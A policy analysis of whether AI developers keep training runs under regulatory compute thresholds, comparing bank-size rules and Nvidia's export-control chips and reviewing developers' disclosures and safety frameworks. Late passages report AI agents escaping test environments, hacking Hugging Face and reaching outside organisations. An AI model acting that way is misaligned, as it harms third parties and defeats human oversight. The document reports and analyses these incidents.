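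The best evidence that the rules caused the bunching comes from what happened when they were relaxed. After Congress eased the act in 2018, Alvero and colleagues found that the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost vanished at $50 billion. From 2020 a new framework replaced the $50 billion threshold with others, including $100 billion and $250 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) reports that banks then grew past $50 billion at roughly twice the previous rate, while new bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Even so, five banks crossed $100 billion under the new framework, compared with four earlier in the study period.

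Bunching just below a threshold is hard to detect when few companies are near it. In 2016 Liberty Street Economics couldn't draw a conclusion about the $50 billion threshold, and the Cleveland Fed didn't analyse a $700 billion threshold because only six banks were anywhere near it. A bunching test on frontier AI models has the same weakness.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is the clearest example of a company designing a product to fit a threshold. In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and said it would normally refuse one. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the second limit as 600 gigabytes per second. This rate matters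 because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

A chip had to be under only one of the limits to escape the rule, and Nvidia chose the data rate. Its A100 chip exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia was offering China the A800, which ran at 400. It later cut the rate of the newer H100 from 900 to 400 and sold the result as the H800. Both versions for China kept the arithmetic speed that matters for AI. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reports that Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2 chip.

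CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that all this was legal. It also meets the other half of the definition of arbitrage, because US officials concluded that the new chips could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, took a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the data rate as a criterion, so arithmetic speed alone could bring a chip under the rule. The agency measures this speed as "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Export Compliance Daily gives the limit as 4,800. The H800 scores almost 16,000.

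Under a second test, a chip that scores 1,600 or more needs a licence if its performance density, which is its score divided by its area, is 5.92 or higher. Without this test, a buyer could have put together the same computing power from more small chips. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling certain chips just below the main limits.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. This time it cut the arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H100's and restored the full data rate of 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which helps when running a model to answer users' questions. The H20 scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the notification tier started. For training, the new measure worked much better than the old one, since a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. The government extended the licence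 requirement to the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer.

The chip case shows that a market leader will sometimes design products around a threshold, but Nvidia had a much stronger motive than an AI developer would. It couldn't sell a chip over the limit in China without a licence that the US government meant to refuse, so it stood to lose all of those sales. An AI developer that crosses 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP can still sell its model, but has to test it and report on it. Nvidia also kept selling the full H100 in other countries, whereas a developer that trains only one flagship model can't keep it under a threshold for one market and use more compute for the rest.

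### Does training compute have the same features?

Companies in all three cases could control the regulated quantity closely, though banks had less control than the others. Nvidia could set a data rate in the design, and a French firm could put off hiring its fiftieth worker. Banks' bunching is more spread out because customers move their deposits and asset prices change. Training compute is at least as easy to control as headcount, since a developer plans the total in advance and can stop the run on any day.

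French law defines a firm's headcount in several ways and lets the firm calculate the figure it declares, a weakness that French firms seem to have exploited. Training compute has the same weakness, because developers calculate their own totals and there is no agreed method. If reported totals clustered just under 10^25 FLOP, the clustering alone wouldn't show whether developers had trained smaller models or counted in a way that gave lower totals.

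Companies have avoided thresholds even when crossing them would not have cost much. Nvidia faced an enormous cost, but a bank with $10 billion in assets earns roughly $160 million a year, so the 0.41% of earnings that Alvero and colleagues estimate is only about $660,000. That was enough to keep some banks below the line, and it is less than the roughly €1.0 million that The Future Society estimated for a model at the EU's threshold. This supports Ball's view that even a cheap rule can sway a company already close to the line.

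The biggest difference between leading AI developers and banks is that developers would lose more by staying below a threshold, because they grow much faster. The average bank in the study by Alvero and colleagues grew 7.7% a year. At that rate, it takes about 15 months to grow from $10 billion to $11 billion, the range in which a bank is better off staying below $10 billion. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or 10% in about three weeks. A developer whose next model needs four times the compute of its last will usually skip the equivalent range above a compute threshold. A developer whose customers are content with a model of about the same size each year could stay just under the threshold for as long as a bank does.

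## Have the leading developers held their training runs under the lines?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have routinely trained their flagship models above the EU's threshold, often by a factor of three or more. xAI has also clearly crossed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably have, but GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, probably fell short of it.

The companies provide very little of this information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models, so outsiders can't estimate training compute simply by multiplying parameters by tokens. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of AI models and infers missing figures.

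### The compute record

The table gives Epoch's estimates for well-known flagships, with the thresholds that applied or were on the way when each came out.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | None |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Announced December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | US order at 10^26; EU line under negotiation |
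| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | US order; EU line agreed but not yet law |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | US order; EU Act in force nine days later |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | EU line in law, duties six months away; no US line |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, probably too low | As for Grok 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | EU duties ten weeks away; no US line |
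| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | EU duties weeks away; state lines proposed |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | About 5 × 10^25 | EU duties apply; state lines proposed |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Not disclosed | EU duties apply; California's begin three weeks later |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Not disclosed | EU and California duties apply |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | EU summary dated September 2026 | Not disclosed | As for GPT-5.5, and the EU can now impose fines |

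Grok 4 is the largest run in the table, and an Epoch AI page still listed it as the largest known in summer 2026. That may be out of date, because the same page put the largest data centre at the equivalent of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists one equivalent to 1.5 million.

The public compute figures stop at about the time the legal duties begin. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, but the summary isn't detailed enough to work out the training compute. OpenAI ticks the same box, "more than 10 trillion" text tokens, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). The box has no upper limit, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of parameters. At exactly 10 trillion tokens, a model passes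 10^25 FLOP with 167 billion active parameters and 10^26 with 1.67 trillion. Maynard, who collects these summaries, points out that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion parameters all fall in the same band. At 10 trillion tokens, training the open model would have taken about a fiftieth of the compute at the EU's threshold.

### Bunching at 10^25

By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it gave a compute figure for 25 of them. Those 25 fall into the following bands, each covering a doubling of compute.

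| Training compute (FLOP) | Models with an estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 |
| 1.6 to 3.2 × 10^26 | 0 |
| 3.2 to 6.4 × 10^26 | 1 |

Nine models are in the first band above the EU's threshold, including Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at 1.6 × 10^25. If developers had been avoiding the threshold, there should be a gap there, as there is among French firms with slightly more than 50 employees. Three models from smaller developers are at 1.1 × 10^25, and slightly less compute would have kept them out of the EU's stricter regime.

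If developers were avoiding the threshold, models would cluster just below it, and the list doesn't extend that far. Epoch did find 22 more models that it thought were under 10^25, though it couldn't rule out that they were over. If all 22 took between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, the band below the threshold would hold more than twice as many models as the band above. Even that wouldn't be strong evidence of avoidance, because small training runs are far more common than large ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes this as a fairly consistent pattern since 2010, long before anyone proposed a threshold.

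Some models just under the threshold also have an ordinary commercial explanation. Meta used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train Llama 3 70B, the medium-sized model in its family, but almost four times the threshold to train a larger one, Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably fall under 10^25 FLOP too, because they are small. Developers have a reason to build small models regardless of the threshold, because they cost less to run each time a customer uses them.

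### How far off the estimates can be

When a company publishes too little, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute implied by the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch checked the method by hiding the true compute of several models in turn and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0.

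Five of the models in that check were actually under the EU's threshold, but the method placed the two closest to it above it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25.

With a typical error, the estimate for a model trained on 9 × 10^24 FLOP could fall anywhere from 4.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^25. Suppose a dozen developers had all stopped at 9 × 10^24 to avoid the EU's rules. If errors go up about as often as down, five or six of those models would appear above the threshold and the rest would be spread out below it, so the estimates would show no pile-up. Bunching would be visible despite errors of this size only if it involved a large share of all the models near the threshold.

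Direct estimates from hardware or parameters are better, and Epoch marks nine entries on the list as high-precision, but none of them is a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The labels in Epoch AI's wider database, *Data on AI Models*, also allow for large errors. A "Confident" entry is accurate to within a factor of three, a "Likely" one to within ten, and a "Speculative" one to within thirty.

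Which side of a threshold a model falls on can also depend on judgement. Inflection, a start-up, reported that its Inflection-2 model had taken 10^25 FLOP, the figure the EU later adopted as its threshold. For its successor, Inflection-2.5, the company said only that it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 on the reasonable assumption that the better model must have taken at least as much compute as the earlier one.

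Developers also released or announced every model on the list before the EU's duties began on 2 August 2025. They have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, and a company that released a flagship in 2024 could expect to have replaced it by then. The absence of a gap above 10^25 therefore shows that developers didn't adjust their models in advance, when they had little reason to.

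### Bunching at 10^26

No model on the list falls just under the American threshold. The highest estimate below it is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, and the next one up is 1.5 × 10^26, for Claude Opus 4. A developer deliberately staying under the threshold would probably have stopped somewhere in between. But two or three models are too few for a bunching test, just as six large banks were too few for economists to run one. Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is a guess within a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model could be on either side of the threshold. Eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate.

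The figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company had trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and explained that it had better evidence about the chips and the duration than about the FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If OpenAI achieved 40% of that, the low end of both ranges gives

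40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

and the high end gives 5.7 × 10^26. To get back to 6.4 × 10^25, one has to take the smallest cluster, the shortest run and only about 20% of peak speed. OpenAI therefore probably crossed 10^26 with GPT-4.5, about five months before it released GPT-5.

This matters because President Biden's executive order, with its 10^26 threshold, was in force until 20 January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only 38 days after that, so a run of 90 days or more must have started under the order. The same goes for Grok 3, which came out four weeks after the revocation. At 40% of peak speed, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP takes 133 days on 100,000 H100s, and 67 days on 200,000. xAI and probably OpenAI were willing to train past a threshold that would have obliged them to report to the federal government. (Both may have hoped, once Trump won the election in November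 2024, that they would never have to file much.)

A binding threshold could have produced one pattern in the data. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the very largest runs were growing fivefold a year. At first glance, the leading developers seem to have hit a ceiling somewhere below 10^26 FLOP.

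The law is a poor explanation for this ceiling. The ceiling stayed in place through most of 2025, when the United States had no threshold in force. Developers had also found a cheaper way to improve their models, as the GPT-5 case shows. After Ethan Mollick wrote about the new models of early 2025, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduces. Anthropic would have had no reason to volunteer this if it planned to stay under 10^26.

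### GPT-5

GPT-5 is the strongest candidate for a flagship model that a leading developer kept under the American threshold. Epoch's median estimate of its training compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is five times the EU threshold and half the American one. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the true figure is between 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-5 was almost certainly over the EU threshold and probably under the American one.

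It also broke with OpenAI's past practice. Each whole-number generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing that trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5.

Epoch's explanation starts with how developers split their compute. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, used to take about a hundred times as much compute as post-training, in which the developer refines the model's behaviour. Around September 2024, researchers worked out how to use much more post-training to teach models to reason through problems. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less because the starting amount was so small. Epoch roughly estimates that the new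 methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and still match the original model.

According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, which would have given it something better still. Post-training at that scale needs many experiments, which run more slowly on large models, and a lot of specially prepared data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI needed a better product quickly, and a smaller model was the fastest way to get one. It would also be cheaper to run, although Epoch is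 unsure how much that mattered.

Regulation isn't among the reasons Epoch gives. Epoch was inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside and could have missed one, but a legal motive would add little to the commercial one, which would have existed even if no state had proposed a threshold. On Epoch's illustrative figures, the smaller run saved about $180 million. Compliance for a model at 10^26 FLOP would have cost around €1.4 million by The Future Society's estimate, or €14 million if that estimate is ten times too low.

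The dates don't fit avoidance well either. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, no American threshold was in force. New York's legislature had passed its bill, and California's was still pending. The EU's duties had begun five days earlier, and GPT-5 was well over the threshold for them. This would be arbitrage only if OpenAI had designed its flagship model around state laws that might never pass, while accepting EU duties that carried far larger fines.

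Although OpenAI used less compute on the final run, its spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to projections cited by Epoch. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took only 9.6% of such spending at OpenAI in 2024. Final runs probably account for a larger share of actual operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Still, most of the computing that goes into a model like GPT-5 happens outside the run that produces it, and much of it won't count towards a legal threshold. Whatever OpenAI's motive, its new approach made the regulated number a worse measure of the effort behind the model.

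### Did OpenAI treat GPT-5 as covered anyway?

OpenAI's own safety rules applied to GPT-5 regardless of its compute. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that, as a precaution, it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level. It did not have definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A company using a low compute count to avoid safety work would be unlikely to choose the stricter category voluntarily.

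The legal position is less clear. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both California's law and the EU's. The framework covers any model that is a frontier model under the first or a systemic-risk model under the second, so it covers a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP under the European definition. If OpenAI follows the framework, it avoids very little testing when a model falls below California's threshold. It could still avoid California's reporting requirements and penalties. The framework doesn't name the models it covers, so outsiders can't check how OpenAI has classified GPT-5 or its successors.

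OpenAI's public statements don't show whether it has kept its training runs under the lines. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused the company of breaking California's law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". That could be true whether OpenAI met the law's duties or wasn't subject to them. Anthropic has been clearer about at least one model. It reports in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it ran tests under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy laws of this kind.

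A model can also come under the American rules after its release. California adds the compute used for later modifications to the original total, and Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. A model that started at 5 × 10^25 FLOP could pass 10^26 through a series of upgrades, and the published estimates might never reflect this, because Epoch counts a model and its post-trained variants once. OpenAI has started afresh fairly often, though, declaring GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra to be new models, not modifications of earlier ones.

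### What can be inferred about motive

The leading developers have chosen larger models over lighter treatment under the EU's threshold. They knew the number from the end of 2023 and could have trained smaller models, but they went on training models several times too big to qualify, as the racing argument predicts.

The evidence on the American threshold is thinner, because outsiders couldn't detect a lawful decision to trim a run. If a developer planned a model of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and cut it to 9.5 × 10^25 to stay out of California's law, the difference would be 14%. The best available method for estimating a secretive company's training compute is typically off by more than 100%. Outsiders could learn why the company trimmed the run only from its planning documents or from somebody who had read them.

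Developers' choices in 2026 would be the best evidence, because California's duties have applied only since January, but there are hardly any figures for that year. A lack of hardware can no longer explain why a leading developer would stay under 10^26 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, a rate that would reach 10^26 FLOP in about six days. The 1.5-million-chip data centre in Epoch's November figures would take about two days.

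If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026. A company that kept its flagship under the American threshold would then be using at most about a twenty-fifth of its biggest rival's training compute. Epoch expected OpenAI to use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5, once it had learned to apply the new post-training methods at a larger scale. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figure that would confirm this.

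## Have leading developers avoided obligations by other means?

A developer can reduce its obligations without shrinking a training run, because most safety rules also depend on terms such as "frontier" or "release", which the developer is usually the first to interpret. Relabelling a model doesn't make it less capable, so the racing argument gives no reason to think that leading developers would refrain from it.

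### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report it normally publishes with a new model. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

No law required a card at that point. President Trump had revoked the federal order three months earlier, and the EU's duties were still four months away. But in July 2023, OpenAI, Google and five other companies had voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models, but only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier. They didn't specify whether that meant the frontier in 2023 or on the day of release. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4, which the White House text named as an example of the frontier, so OpenAI owed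 a report if the promise referred to the 2023 frontier, but probably not if it referred to the frontier at release, since OpenAI already had stronger models.

OpenAI took the second view. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that when the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it argued that the model brought no new modalities (types of input or output) and didn't surpass its reasoning model o3. Its advertising had stressed the improvement over an older model, GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own comparison, paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. Both claims can be true, because a model can be a big improvement for programmers and still fall short of the company's best.

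The missing card would have been useful, though. Developers had been building products on GPT-4.1 for a month when it reached ChatGPT and VentureBeat reported its safety scores. It scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, which was worse than o3 and even the small GPT-4o-mini. It did much better on jailbreak prompts written by people, scoring 0.96.

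OpenAI relied on its own definition to keep the better model and drop the report. This isn't strictly "arbitrage", because there was no legal rule to avoid.

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before GPT-4.1, also without a model card. It couldn't have used OpenAI's explanation, because the model went straight to the top of a leading public ranking. Google called the release "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told journalists that such releases were a limited way to get feedback, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. But within a week, Google had opened the model to everyone who used the free Gemini app. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the first release, and outside experts complained that it contained very little about dangerous capabilities.

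That report was late, but it was still published. Now that laws apply, the label shouldn't help a developer avoid obligations in the EU, because a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it commercially, whether or not it charges and whatever it calls the release. California leaves more room. SB 53 requires the transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, but its definition of "deploy" excludes giving third parties access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model. A developer could argue that a public trial is an evaluation. That argument would be weak for a trial with millions of ordinary users, but a trial with a few hundred business customers would be harder to classify.

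### When the law fixes the label

SB 53 also defines "frontier" by a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP instead of leaving the definition to developers. This prevents a company from deciding that a model above the threshold isn't frontier, but some very capable models fall below it and so don't legally count as frontier.

Anthropic may now have several frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026 its co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute its models need. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than that amount to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心) reported the post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

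This counts against the simple version of the racing argument, which predicts that a frontier company must cross the American threshold with each new flagship. It also means that SB 53's duty to publish a report at release doesn't cover most of the year's Claude models, unless later modifications have pushed their total training compute over the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may well cover them, since "far less than 10^26" can still be more than 10^25.

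Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose these sizes because of the law. As with GPT-5, cheaper training is a sufficient explanation, and a company using the threshold to avoid obligations would be unlikely to announce the fact. Anthropic also publishes system cards for its major models regardless. But if it published a less detailed card for one of these models, or none at all, California would have no claim under the release-report rule.

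### Products withheld from Europe

Some companies have responded to European law by keeping products out of Europe. Meta announced in July 2024 that it wouldn't release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for Llama 3.2 that September gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal versions, and its Llama 4 licence repeated the exclusion in April 2025.

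The compute threshold can't be the reason. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU, although it had used nearly four times the compute at the threshold. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta kept from Europeans, has 17 billion active parameters and learned from about 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than half the threshold. Data protection law is a more likely cause, since European regulators had just asked Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts.

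Other cases also involve different laws or only a delay. Apple held back its AI features from the EU in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU until about eleven weeks later. These were withdrawals rather than arbitrage. Meta's case is slightly different because its models are open-weight, so copies can reach Europeans even if the licence excludes them.

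### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so the meaning of any vague wording in them becomes a legal question. The first public dispute over such wording began in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also treats the model as High in biology, but not in AI self-improvement. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with High cyber capability, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

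According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said its framework requires the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify what it meant.

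The second step in that defence is weaker than the first. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

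OpenAI complied if its reading is right, and broke the law, through evasion or by mistake, if the Midas Project's reading is right. Neither would be arbitrage, which would require something in between, such as a company drafting its framework loosely so that it can settle the meaning later. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI did this on purpose, but its clarification appeared on the day of the release it affected, and in a safety report rather than in the framework. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, a step that a company avoids if it can call the change a clarification.

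The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires developers to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it, and lets them change it if they need to. That freedom also makes arbitrage less valuable in California, because a large developer that dislikes a commitment can usually rewrite it openly.

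### Does European law reach internal testing?

Developers build and test their strongest models months before releasing them. Anthropic's December 2026 charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above the best model Anthropic had released. If a law applies only from release, it doesn't cover the most capable models in existence during those months.

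This became a practical question in the summer of 2026. During internal tests, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the AI Office found these insufficient. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

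Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover what happened. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

There are at least two answers to these lawyers. First, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real companies' systems. This isn't conclusive, because the Act's drafters had planned trials in mind, not escapes. Second, the Act's recitals suggest that a model used only in-house can still count as on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products might qualify.

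Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. This warning is urgent because OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of future ones.

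The Commission seems to think it has a case against OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

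Lawyers have identified this gap, but neither company has visibly used it so far. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which a company relying on the exemption would have had little reason to do. A developer engaged in arbitrage would keep its best model in "testing" for a long time while using it to write code and design the next model. Commercial pressure discourages this for any model a company can sell, but less so for one used mainly for AI research, because the company benefits most by keeping that model to itself.

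California has less of a problem here because SB 53 makes large developers report on risks from internal use. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing.

### Moving a capability threshold

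Besides rewriting a capability threshold in its own safety policy, a company can change the safeguards the threshold triggers, or its judgement about whether a model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties each level of dangerous capability to an "AI Safety Level" (ASL). ASL-3 requires security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters). On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed this standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against employees who already had access to the systems that process them. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3 for the first time.

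Anthropic described the change as minor and published it in the policy's list of revisions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that outsiders couldn't judge how minor it was without knowing how many employees had such access. He also argued that weakening a requirement just before having to meet it defeats the purpose of setting one in advance.

That objection seems right to me as a matter of principle, whatever the size of the change.

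Anthropic kept the ASL-3 label but dropped part of what it had committed to under that label. This is very close to arbitrage, except that Anthropic had set the rule itself and no law enforced it at the time. Under SB 53, a company could still make such a change today if it published the change and justified it.

Some policies set out in advance when a developer may weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic included a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, reasoning that it would add little to a danger someone else had already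 created.

The reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can loosen everyone's commitments. The competition that leads companies to cross compute thresholds would then also lead them to weaken their safeguards. Because the clauses are public and conditional, a company that invoked one would be following the terms of its commitment rather than exploiting a loophole.

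The judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold is the hardest part for outsiders to check. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher biology threshold, which covers assistance with novel chemical or biological weapons. It was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the decision but doubted that threshold tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Because an independent critic agreed with it, the decision is poor evidence of gaming, even though it favoured Anthropic.

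OpenAI went the other way on cybersecurity. It gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its top rating, "Critical", which under its 2025 framework calls for safeguards during development as well as at release. The UK AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), found that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but the institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's rating. A company that chose its ratings to minimise its duties would have stopped at "High". (A frightening rating can also advertise a model's power, so the choice wasn't purely a sacrifice.)

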